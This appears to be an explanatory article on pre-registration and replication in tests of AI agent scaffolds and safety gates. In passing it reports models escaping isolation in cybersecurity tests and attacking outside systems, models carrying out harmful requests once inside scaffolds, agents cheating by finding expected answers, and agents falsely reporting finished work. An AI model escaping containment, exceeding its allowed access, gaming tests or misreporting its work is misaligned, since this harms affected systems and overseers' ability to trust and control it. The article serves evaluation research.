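# Pre-registration and replication in tests of AI agent scaffolds and governance interventions

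## Models, scaffolds and governance interventions

An AI agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools and lets it act over many steps. Agents write code, search the web and fill in forms. Developers and researchers claim that one scaffold makes a model perform better than another does, or that an added rule, checkpoint or supervisor makes an agent safer. Both kinds of claim need to be tested by experiment, and the experiments are easy to get wrong. An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, and the people running the test have many defensible choices about what to count and how.

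Medicine and psychology have dealt with similar problems for longer, and two of their remedies are relevant to tests of AI agents. Pre-registration means depositing a time-stamped, unalterable record of the hypotheses, design and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. Replication means collecting new data to test an existing claim. How much either helps in testing agents depends on what an agent consists of and exactly what researchers claim to have changed in it.

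### One coding task, step by step

A base model is the trained model without any software around it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the term this way, though elsewhere in machine learning it can mean a model before fine-tuning. A base model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory between calls. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, says in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that the model "answers one prompt and stops". Its output can include a request to run a program, but something else has to run the program.

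The division of labour is clear in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which follows a single task through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The README is the file that introduces a software project to its readers.

The scaffold puts that sentence at the end of a longer prompt, after standing instructions, a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user's permission, and the name of the current folder. The model outputs a little reasoning and a tool call, in this case a structured request to run `cat README.md`, the command that prints the file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the README's text to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. If the next output is another tool call, the scaffold runs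 that too. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it did the work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of the environment afterwards). For example, a booking agent can finish by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

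Scaffolds differ at every point of this loop. Each pass makes the prompt longer, and every model has a limit on how much text one call can take. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list. The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, which offers the model a single tool, does not shorten the history, so the attempt stops when it no longer fits (Liu and Han, 2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*). Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, sort a scaffold's contents into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing (hard limits on which files, networks and programs the agent can reach), permissions, checks and logs, and retries and timeouts. They drew the list from coding agents and treat its fit to other agents as a hypothesis.

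Many authors say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Gertler and colleagues report that some writers use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before the model runs and "harness" for the program that runs it, but that the two overlap in practice because the running program keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool list. They use "harness" for the whole layer. "Scaffold" avoids confusion with the other meanings of "harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points to the test harness of software engineering and to the evaluation suites that machine-learning researchers call harnesses. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs the tests, from an "agent harness (or scaffold)", which is part of what the tests examine.

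### What a test of an agent examines

Anyone who tests an agent tests a model and a scaffold together. Liu and Han define useful terms for such tests. A configuration is one base model in one scaffold with one fixed set of settings, on one set of tasks. A trial is one attempt at one task. A run is one trial of every task in the set, and a rerun repeats the run with nothing changed. They ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash in the scaffold Claude Code on 45 hard programming tasks, and it passed 22 on the first run and 19 on the rerun.

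The point matters more for safety than for test scores, because much safety testing still examines the base model on its own. Testers usually describe a hypothetical situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent the behaviour of an agent built on the same model. The agent's input is a long stream of files, emails and messages in which nobody has flagged the morally relevant fact. Its output is a series of commands, each of which may be harmless on its own, whereas a questionnaire offers two or three options. The agent also acts over many steps and responds to the results, and its scaffold guides its reasoning between steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused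 harmful requests often carried out the same requests once inside a scaffold.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question still open. A newer figure supports the same conclusion, though it comes from the developer, OpenAI, and from only one evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI then found in preliminary experiments that the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task's scope can fall more than 100-fold when they run in the production scaffold with its system prompt rather than in the research set-up. If an effect near that size holds up, a claim about a model's safety is of little use unless it specifies the scaffold.

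### Three kinds of governance intervention

A governance intervention is a rule, gate, sanction, oversight step or law meant to change the behaviour of an AI system or of the people who build or use it. These interventions vary widely, so it helps to sort them by whose behaviour they target.

Some interventions are part of the agent system. In Gertler and colleagues' example scaffold, a research agent may search and read freely but needs the user's approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form. Such a rule can be a sentence in the prompt, which the model may not follow, or code that holds the action back whatever the model outputs, and the two look alike in a product description. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, built a gate in code that approves, revises, blocks or escalates each proposed action, and report that unsafe executions fell from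 88% to 0%. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) offers a parallel from medicine, where prescribing a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration. These checks apply to the act of prescribing, so nobody has to audit the doctor's reasoning.

Oversight procedures rely on people to check what an agent does. A company might have a second engineer approve every change an agent makes to a live system, or have staff read a sample of transcripts each week. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, list human oversight of high-impact actions as a separate requirement, alongside enforceable rules and auditable logs. How well an oversight procedure works depends on how attentive and how busy the reviewers are and on what they get to read, so a test of the procedure is partly a test of the reviewers.

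Laws and standards bind companies, so they affect an agent only through what those companies do in response. Researchers cannot test a statute as they would a gate, by running an agent many times with and without it. Gertler and colleagues point to documentation duties in the EU AI Act and to provisions in Colorado and South Korea that touch on scaffolds, but none of these prescribes a common record of what a scaffold contains. Some standards govern the testing itself. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026). That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

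Real interventions mix these kinds. For example, a gate that pauses the agent until a person decides combines software that triggers the pause with an oversight procedure for the decision.

### An approval gate, and what its makers claim

Suppose a team has a coding agent that maintains a company's servers. The team adds an approval gate to the scaffold, which holds any command from the model that would delete data, change access rights or send files outside the company until a person approves or refuses it. The team then runs 100 episodes without the gate and 100 with it. Each episode is one attempt at one task, and the team counts at most one unsafe action per episode. It then makes a common kind of claim, that unsafe actions fell by a third, from 12 to 8 per 100 episodes.

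The agent does not behave identically on every run, so rerunning the old version might have moved the count from 12 to 8, or from 12 to 16, by chance.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) separates a violation attempt, in which an agent chooses a prohibited action, from a realized violation, in which the action takes effect. Which of these did the team count when it reported a fall from 12 to 8? If it counted realized violations, did the reviewer approve the remaining eight, or did they involve commands that the gate does not cover? The same work also counts compliant completions, which are tasks finished without a realized violation. An agent that does nothing commits no unsafe actions, so how many of the tasks did the gated agent finish?

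To judge whether the comparison was fair, a reader would also want to know whether both sets of episodes used the same tasks, model version and time limits, and whether the team changed a second thing by rewriting the agent's instructions while building the gate. The reader would also want to know who sat at the approval screen and whether that person knew the episodes were a test.

The team tested one base model in one scaffold, so the results may not transfer to other models. Liu and Han found that a scaffold that trailed its rivals on one model led on another, as measured by plain task success. Similarly, a gate that helps one model may not help another, or even the same model after an update.

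### The statistical terms

The 100 episodes without the gate are the control arm. An arm is a group of trials that all get the same treatment, and the control arm is the one that does not get what is being tested. It shows what would have happened anyway. On its own, a count of 8 unsafe actions in 100 episodes would not show whether the gate had any effect. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the arms differ in nothing but the gate. Liu and Han call the rerun "the missing control" in comparisons of scaffolds, because it shows how much a result changes when there is no treatment.

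A false positive is a result that indicates an effect where none exists. Researchers cannot rule out false positives, so they set a rate they will accept, by convention often 5%. At that rate, a test of a gate that does nothing still has a one in twenty chance of producing a "significant" effect. The rate applies to each test separately, so a team that tests a useless gate on twenty unrelated measures should expect about one false positive.

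A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far off the estimate could be because of chance. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Other levels work the same way. Liu and Han compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on several hundred tasks and found that, averaged over four models, Claude Code's pass rate was 0.2 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The interval includes zero, so the data do not show which scaffold is better on average. But it is narrow enough that an average gap of, say, five points would be very hard to reconcile with the data. A wide interval that included zero would have been compatible with a large difference as well as none, though people often misread such a result as proof that there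 is no effect. The team with the approval gate reported 12 and 8 without an interval.

A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance. If the team had written down, before the first episode, that it would count realized violations across all tasks and compare the two arms with one named test, the result of that test would be confirmatory. If someone instead sorts the finished episodes by type of task and notices that nearly the whole drop comes from database work, that finding is exploratory. It may well be true, and good hypotheses often start this way, but an independent test of it requires new episodes, because any 200 episodes will contain some striking pattern if someone sorts them in enough ways. A team misleads readers when it publishes an exploratory finding as though it had predicted it, and a pre-registration lets outsiders check whether it did.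 The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists pre-registration as best practice for AI evaluations.

Reproduction repeats the analysis on the original data or code. For example, a second team would take the logs of the 200 episodes and check whether it also counts 12 and 8. Replication tests the same claim on new data. Here the team would install the gate, run new episodes in both arms, and check whether unsafe actions fall again.

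## What pre-registration is for, and the case against it

A pre-registration for the approval-gate experiment would fit on two pages. The team would state that it expects the gate to reduce realized violations and that it will run 100 episodes per arm on a named set of tasks. It would also commit to discarding an episode only if the server fails before the agent's first command, and to comparing the counts from the two arms with one named test at the 5% level. The team would then submit the plan to OSF or AsPredicted, two online registries that social scientists use. Both sites time-stamp the plan, as Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues explain in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), and the team can publish it at once or keep it private until later. The team would then run the episodes, follow the plan as closely as it could, and report any departure.

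Pre-registration is older than the current worry about replication. Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, mainly to help recruit patients. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern form to parapsychology, where a journal editor in the 1970s asked experimenters to write down their hypotheses and designs before they began. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki now requires researchers to register every clinical study before recruiting the first subject.

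That deadline is easy to apply in a drug trial but harder to apply where researchers reuse existing data, as they mostly do in natural language processing (NLP). Hofman and colleagues would let researchers look at each variable on its own before registering, to find missing or miscoded values, but not at how the predictors relate to the outcome.

### Practices that people confuse with it

A registered report is a pre-registration with peer review added. Reviewers judge the question and the method, and a journal or conference decides whether to accept the study before any data are collected. A null result therefore has the same chance of publication as a positive one. However, somebody has to find qualified reviewers for work that does not exist yet. Machine-learning researchers often call both practices pre-registration. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted two workshops under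 that name in 2020 and 2021, but they reviewed and accepted papers before the experiments were run, so the papers were registered reports. Søgaard and colleagues also have registered reports in mind, and several of their objections apply only to those.

A held-out test set is data that developers set aside while they build a model and use once, at the end, to measure how well the model does on new examples. This guards against a model that has merely fitted the noise in its training examples. The test set does not settle which outcome the researchers will predict, how they will score success, or what they will compare the model with.

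Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could commit a dated plan to their code repository. This works if someone outside the team can vouch for the date. The owner of a private Git repository can rewrite its history and choose the dates on its entries, so a plan stored there gives outsiders little proof of when it was written.

Authors usually complete reporting checklists at the end of a project, while writing up, to confirm that they have stated details such as the computing budget and the random seeds (the numbers that initialise a program's random choices). Checklists make papers easier to reproduce, but a team could honestly tick every box after running twenty analyses and describing only one.

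### What twenty analyses do to a 5% error rate

Suppose the approval gate has no effect, and the team runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate. Each analysis has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If the gate has no effect and a team runs five independent analyses at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. With ten analyses, it is 40%. In a two-sided test, half of the false positives make the gate look harmful, and the team may be less keen to publish those. With twenty analyses, the chance of at least one false positive in the gate's favour is about 40%.

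A study can easily reach 20 analyses. Two ways of counting an unsafe action (attempts or realized violations), two ways of treating episodes that crashed, and five types of task give 20 combinations. These analyses all draw on the same 200 episodes, so they are not independent, and the chance of at least one false positive is below 64%. It is still at least 23%, because the five types of task share no episodes and produce that chance by themselves.

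The team also has a motive to keep looking, because its result is not statistically significant. A standard test of 12 unsafe actions against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.35, which means that a gate with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time.

Running only one test does not remove the problem if the team picked the test after seeing the counts. An analyst who tests only database work because the drop was there would have tested file transfers if the drop had been there instead. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. It can happen without dishonesty, since each choice of test looks sensible to a researcher who has already seen the data.

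Pre-registration lets readers know which false-positive calculation applies. If the team registered one analysis, the false-positive rate for that analysis is 5%. If the team wants to use all 20, it can register them all and require each to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. This rule, called the Bonferroni correction, brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%.

### The record in psychology and medicine

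*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using large samples and, when available, the original materials. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the originals.

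The 97% is suspicious even without the replications. If every hypothesis in those journals had been true, and every study had had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 80% of the results should have been significant, so something was filtering them. Journals may have rejected null results, researchers may not have written them up, or analysts may have tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. The replication rates cannot show how much each contributed, and some effects may have failed to reappear because the participants or the setting differed. The project is therefore good evidence of a problem that pre-registration partly addresses, but it did not test whether pre-registration works. Laboratory biology has a similar record. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe an eight-year project that aimed to repeat 193 cancer experiments,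 completed 50, and found effects 85% smaller on average.

Heart medicine offers a more direct comparison. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is designed to test, appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered there before publication.

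Kaplan and Irvin checked some rival explanations. Later trials might have been less likely to show a benefit if more of them compared new drugs with effective ones, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Nearly all the later trials had industry involvement, which one would expect to make favourable results more likely. Twelve of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so almost half could have reported a success if the investigators had been free to choose their headline result afterwards.

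The comparison still cannot show that registration caused the change, as Kaplan and Irvin say. Routine heart care improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute took a more direct part in running the later trials. Every trial in the sample after 2000 was registered and no earlier trial was, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of other changes over time.

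"Registered" is also a weak term here, because it means registered before publication, not before the trial began. By the start dates in Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so they could not have been registered there before they started. Their investigators may well have fixed the primary outcome in an internal protocol, but the public record does not prove it. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* gives a base rate for comparison. It covers 120 very large trials from across medicine, of which 33 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Large trials often fail to show a significant benefit, but 2 in 25 is low even by that standard.

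Since then, researchers have compared registered with unregistered studies in psychology. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers the early results encouraging because registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Registration may explain this difference by restraining researchers, but the difference could also arise because careful researchers are more likely to register, a possibility that Hofman and colleagues raise.

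### The argument, and whether theory makes it unnecessary

Because the historical evidence is suggestive at best, the case for pre-registration rests heavily on an argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. A significance test has its stated error rate only if the results did not influence the choice of test.
2. Researchers who can see results tend to let them influence that choice, often without noticing.
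3. Readers of the finished paper cannot tell whether this happened.
4. A dated plan lets them tell.
5. The benefit is worth the time and trouble.

The best-known attack on the statistical case for pre-registration comes from mathematical psychology. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it. An earlier draft, "Preregistration is redundant, at best", went further, arguing that multiple testing is a problem only for people who choose their comparisons more or less at random, because a good theory dictates which comparisons to make. On this view, pre-registering a random guess adds nothing to its value if it happens to come true, and an explanation thought of afterwards can still be good if it survives equally hard tests.

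Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who promotes pre-registration, went through the draft almost sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* and found ten points of agreement. He accepts that registration does not make up for weak theory, and that older data can support a theory if nobody used them to construct it. But he challenges the critics to name one psychological theory that dictates a single analysis, and does not believe they can. Even astrophysicists, whose theories are much stronger, use blinded analysis, in which the analyst chooses the method before seeing the real results.

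Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, replied that by "redundant" they had meant only that pre-registration is not diagnostic of good science. Wagenmakers had already granted that, so much of the quarrel was about the title. The remaining question, how tightly theory constrains the analyst in a given field, is empirical. In research on AI agents, theory currently hardly constrains the analyst at all. No theory of agents settles whether a test of an approval gate should count attempted or realized violations, or what to do with an episode that ran out of time. The analyst has to make these choices, so the 64% calculation applies.

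### Exploratory work in machine learning

Many machine-learning researchers would accept all of this but say it has little to do with them, because they explore and rarely test hypotheses. Søgaard and colleagues present the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours pre-registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart's example is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on many languages. The study found, among other things, that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structure. Socart asks how the researchers could have predicted that, or even known which features of language to look at.

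Zeny answers that researchers need not register exploratory work. Socart then worries that if registration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses that they can register, and the odd, brilliant projects will suffer. This is a real drawback, and epidemiologists voiced the same fear when their field debated registration. Zeny says she would welcome a shift towards confirmatory work, though others may not.

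Socart also defends one kind of departure from the plan. In Socart's example, Ann and Bob each expect one training technique to beat its rivals, and each finds that a different technique wins. Ann publishes her result and presents it, rather vaguely, as what she had expected. Bob keeps switching datasets until his favourite technique wins. Ann has hypothesized after the results were known, which methodologists call harking, but she has misled readers less than Bob, whose conclusion comes from his choice of datasets. Zeny replies that Ann should simply relabel the work as exploratory and that a sensible system would let her, which seems right. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call an explanation fitted to known results a postdiction, as opposed to a prediction.

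Some work fits the scheme badly even with labels. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* has reservations about using pre-registration to make the process of building computational models of learning and reasoning transparent. Designing a scaffold is similar, since developers try something, read the transcripts and change it. They can't usefully register that process and don't need to. But claims that one scaffold beats another, or that a gate makes agents safer, predict what will happen on the next set of runs, so they need a confirmatory test however exploratory the work that led to them.

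### Held-out tests and open code

The next objection is that machine learning has its own safeguard against self-deception, the held-out test. Computer scientists adopted it for much the same reason that psychologists adopted registration, and it removes many of the researcher's choices when everyone uses the same benchmark with a fixed score. Hofman and colleagues accept this, and add that a company receiving new data every day will soon discover an overfitted model.

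They describe two weaknesses. One is that researchers are free to choose how to define the problem. In earlier work, some of the same researchers tried to predict how often people would re-post a message on social media. When they asked whether a message would reach ten re-posts, their model was right almost 100% of the time, largely because few messages do. When they asked how many re-posts each message would get, the model explained about 35% of the variation. The data and the type of model were the same, and either figure would have passed a held-out test. A researcher who had tried both could publish only the more impressive result without feeling dishonest.

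The other weakness is that people go back to the test set. Hofman and colleagues gave six doctoral students in machine learning a 90-minute exercise, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers, with a two-part registration form designed to prevent reuse of the test data. Before training a model, the students recorded the outcome, the predictors, the handling of missing data and the measure of success. Before testing, they recorded the final model, whether they had ever opened the test data, and any changes of plan. At the end, the researchers asked what each student would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that would have reused the test data, such as adjusting settings or trying new combinations of predictors.

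The exercise asked only six students from one department a hypothetical question, so it cannot establish how common the habit is, but it does show that some trained people have it even though they know the rule. It also showed a drawback of registering a plan. One student planned to fill gaps in the data with the average value, later decided the most common value would be better, but kept the average because of the form. Ordinarily, the student would have changed the method and recorded the change in the second part of the form, which exists for such cases.

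Vaccaro points out that many experiments on agents have no test set to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. She also argues that publishing the code is not enough. A second team can run the same pipeline and obtain the same numbers, but it cannot see the versions that the authors tried and dropped. Reviewers could in principle try the alternatives themselves, but they have deadlines and would have to pay for the model calls, so they rarely do.

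Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, make an economic version of this objection. They argue that registration made sense when experiments were expensive but has little benefit when one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that high costs used to stop people from trying every variant, and that a registered plan now has to do so instead. Her argument seems stronger for a claim made by a single team. Horton and colleagues would be right if outsiders routinely reran cheap experiments with new variations, which would arguably be better than registration.

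### Plans that prove less than they seem to

A dated plan helps readers only if the researchers wrote it before looking at the data and then kept to it. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining ten brain-injured soldiers, dropping the hypothesis that fails, and registering the one he can already see will succeed. This is very easy to do when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many versions they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers could still lie about this, but they would have to do so on the record.

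The more common problem is that researchers depart from their plans. Audits in psychology have found many departures, and many were made for good reasons. Rubin (2025) bases an objection on these departures, using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test when it would probably have failed, or done less well, if it were false. Rubin concludes that pre-registration does not help readers evaluate severity in Mayo's sense once the rules allow deviations.

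This objection has some merit. If the approval-gate team switches tests halfway through and gives a reason, readers have to judge that reason on its merits, just as they would have without a plan. But without a plan they would not have known about the switch. Similarly, a reader who learns that the team registered realized violations as its outcome but reported attempted ones can ask for the missing number. Being able to see such changes is a smaller benefit than a guaranteed 5% error rate, though enthusiasts sometimes talk as if pre-registration provided that guarantee.

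A public registry also shows which registered studies were never published. Socart doubts that this matters much in NLP, because null results there are worth so little. A researcher needs only one setting where a technique helps to show that it can, but would have to try every setting to show that it doesn't. That is true of open-ended claims, but a claim that one particular gate reduces violations by a third in one configuration is much narrower, and a null result from enough episodes counts directly against it.

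### Time, bureaucracy and risk

Pre-registration takes time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI conferences and journals to require it, but they acknowledge survey evidence that it can lengthen projects and add to stress. The researchers surveyed still recommended it on balance. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* concedes that deciding on an analysis before doing it takes practice.

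Søgaard and colleagues make the most developed case against the delay that pre-registration causes. They argue that NLP moves quickly, its experiments are mostly harmless, and other groups soon correct mistakes. In their view, any procedure that screens out false positives will also screen out some true findings. They fear that registration forms will grow longer every year, and that authors who have publicly committed to an idea will defend it harder. They also think registration may encourage flag-planting, where a researcher claims a topic by announcing a study and scares off others who would have done it better.

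Much of this criticism concerns the peer-reviewed version. Plain pre-registration requires no reviewers or waiting, and researchers who keep the plan private until publication don't publicly claim an idea in advance. The worry that researchers become attached to an idea they have announced applies to both versions. It is plausible, but Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on it.

Their conclusion is milder than their objections. They would require registration only where society has little tolerance for risk, and they contrast a system that detects hate speech on a social network with one that sorts posts by topic, where a mistake wastes some computing time. By that criterion, tests of governance interventions should be among the first to register. If a false positive convinces a company that its approval gate works, the company may run an agent on live servers without an effective safeguard.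 A comparison of two scaffolds on a coding benchmark is a weaker candidate, at least until somebody bases a major decision on it.

### Bad studies with good paperwork

A researcher can register a worthless study. Its measure of success may have little to do with success in use, or its tasks may be unrepresentative, and registration fixes neither problem. If the approval-gate team registers a test on tasks where the agent never has reason to delete anything, the result will be fully confirmatory but won't show whether the gate works. Wagenmakers replies that almost any reasonable method can be applied to a worthless study. Experimenters can, for example, counterbalance a bad experiment, varying the order of its conditions so that the order does not bias the result. His reply is logically fair, but the practical danger is that readers will treat "pre-registered" as a certificate of quality.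 The best example of this danger comes from the reformers themselves.

In November 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported in *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* on 16 new findings from four coordinated laboratories that had followed the best current practices, including pre-registration. The findings replicated well. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director Brian Nosek was one of the investigators, presented the paper as evidence that rigorous practices go with high replicability. The paper stated that its own analyses were also pre-registered.

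The paper's central claim rested on measures and analyses that had not been pre-registered. After Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer wrote a critique, *Nature Human Behaviour* investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice cites "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", contrary to what the article said. It adds that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had misstated the hypotheses that the project set out to test.

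The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who helped design the two-part form for machine learning, reviewed the case for the journal. She had publicly criticised the paper before the journal approached her. The paper said its pilot studies were also registered, but in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) Hullman recalls searching for those registrations and finding only a handful. She also found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant the pilots and sometimes the later confirmatory studies, so the paper had no consistent baseline for calling the replication rate high. In a reply to Hullman's post, Gelman observed that many published papers have the same faults and that this one was judged more strictly, but he did not dispute the retraction.

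The episode embarrassed the advocates of pre-registration, but it is a weak argument against the practice. Critics could establish from the project's public repository what the authors had and had not planned. The mistake was to assume that somebody had already checked. Peer reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication, but the paper came out anyway. Anyone reading a study of agents described as "pre-registered" can make the same comparison in a few minutes by opening the registry entry, checking its date against the first runs, and looking for the headline measure in the plan.

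## What the plan for an AI evaluation has to fix in advance

A registry entry helps a reader only if it covers the choices that could have changed the result. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices for experiments on AI agents, from the model's version to the removal of outliers. Some are familiar from psychology, but others have no counterpart there because psychologists can't reset a volunteer's memory and ask the same question again.

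### From the model version to the stopping rule

The approval-gate team should start by naming its exact model. "GPT-4" covers several versions, including gpt-4-0125-preview, and a team that doesn't specify the version can test two and report only the one on which the gate works. Providers also sometimes change a model's behavior without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends that researchers record the dates they used it. A team that runs a downloaded model can register a hash of the file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the file is altered.

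Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change a model's behaviour considerably, so the plan needs to include the full text of each prompt. In the gate experiment, the two arms may have different prompts. If only the gated agent is told that "some commands require approval", the team is testing the combined effect of the gate and the warning.

Sampling settings control how much chance enters the output. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then draws one. Raising the temperature, one of these settings, makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, which can affect whether a model refuses a request. Published results seldom include these settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results from leaderboards and other public sources, and found no temperature for 93.9% of the combinations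 of model, benchmark and metric.

The budget of tokens, tool calls and time affects both which strategies an agent adopts and how well it performs. Waiting for approval at a gate uses some of that time. If each episode lasts 30 minutes and the reviewer takes ten of them, the gated agent has less time to do its work and to do damage. The team should decide beforehand whether the clock stops while the agent waits.

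Requests to a model often fail for routine reasons, such as an overloaded server, and the scaffold tries again. This is harmless if the retry depends only on the error, but rerunning episodes because the result "looked wrong" is a problem. The plan should therefore specify which errors lead to a retry and how many retries the scaffold may make.

The rule for counting refusals is easy to overlook, since an agent that declines a task commits no violation. Suppose the ungated agent refuses 20 of its 100 episodes and commits 12 violations in the rest, while the gated agent refuses none and commits 8. If the team counts refusals as episodes, the violation rate falls from 12% to 8%, a drop of a third. If the team excludes them, the ungated agent's rate becomes 12 out of 80, or 15%, and the drop is nearly half.

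Parsing turns raw output into data. A script that searches the server log for the standard delete command will miss a deletion made inside a longer program. The team would be right to fix the script when it notices this, but if the runs are already finished, it may look harder for misses in one arm than in the other. Testing the script on pilot logs and then registering it before the runs removes most of the temptation to search unevenly.

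A script cannot score some outcomes, such as whether a file contained confidential material, so researchers often use a second language model to judge them. These judges can have systematic biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position, and their verdicts change between versions. Vaccaro recommends specifying the judge's version and prompt in advance, along with what happens when judges disagree or refuse.

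Exclusion rules can favour one arm even when they look neutral. Gated episodes spend time waiting, so a rule that drops every timed-out episode will probably remove more gated episodes than ungated ones.

The plan also has to fix the stopping rule. If the team tests its results after every tenth of the planned episodes and stops as soon as it finds a significant difference, the textbook false-positive rate for a gate that has no effect is about 19%, not 5%. Running another fifty episodes because the result is close to significant also raises this rate. The team can test early if it registers when it will do so and sets a stricter significance threshold for each test.

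### When the agent cheats

An agent may get credit for a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. An evaluator could count that run as a failure because the agent didn't do the task, drop it because it shows little about the agent's ability, or count it as a success because the agent met the test as written.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, got very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post, METR gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same model and tasks.

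METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, so 270 hours is not a reliable estimate. But the example shows how much a scoring rule can matter. A developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could report whichever figure suited the audience, such as 11 hours for a worried regulator or 270 hours for a customer.

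Nobody can list every way of cheating in advance, but a plan can set a default, such as counting any run as a failure if two reviewers who don't know which arm it came from agree that the agent bypassed the task. The team can still report the other counts, as long as it tells readers which one it chose as the main result before the runs began.

### Cheap runs and many settings

Vaccaro's central argument is that experiments on agents leave the researcher many choices and make them cheap to try, because testing another configuration may take seconds and cost pennies. Experiments on people also leave many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard score leave fewer choices.

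This seems right for most tests of scaffolds and for gates made entirely of code. It applies less well to the approval gate, which needs a person at the screen, because the staff time makes it harder to run twenty versions secretly. Long agent tasks can also cost far more than pennies.

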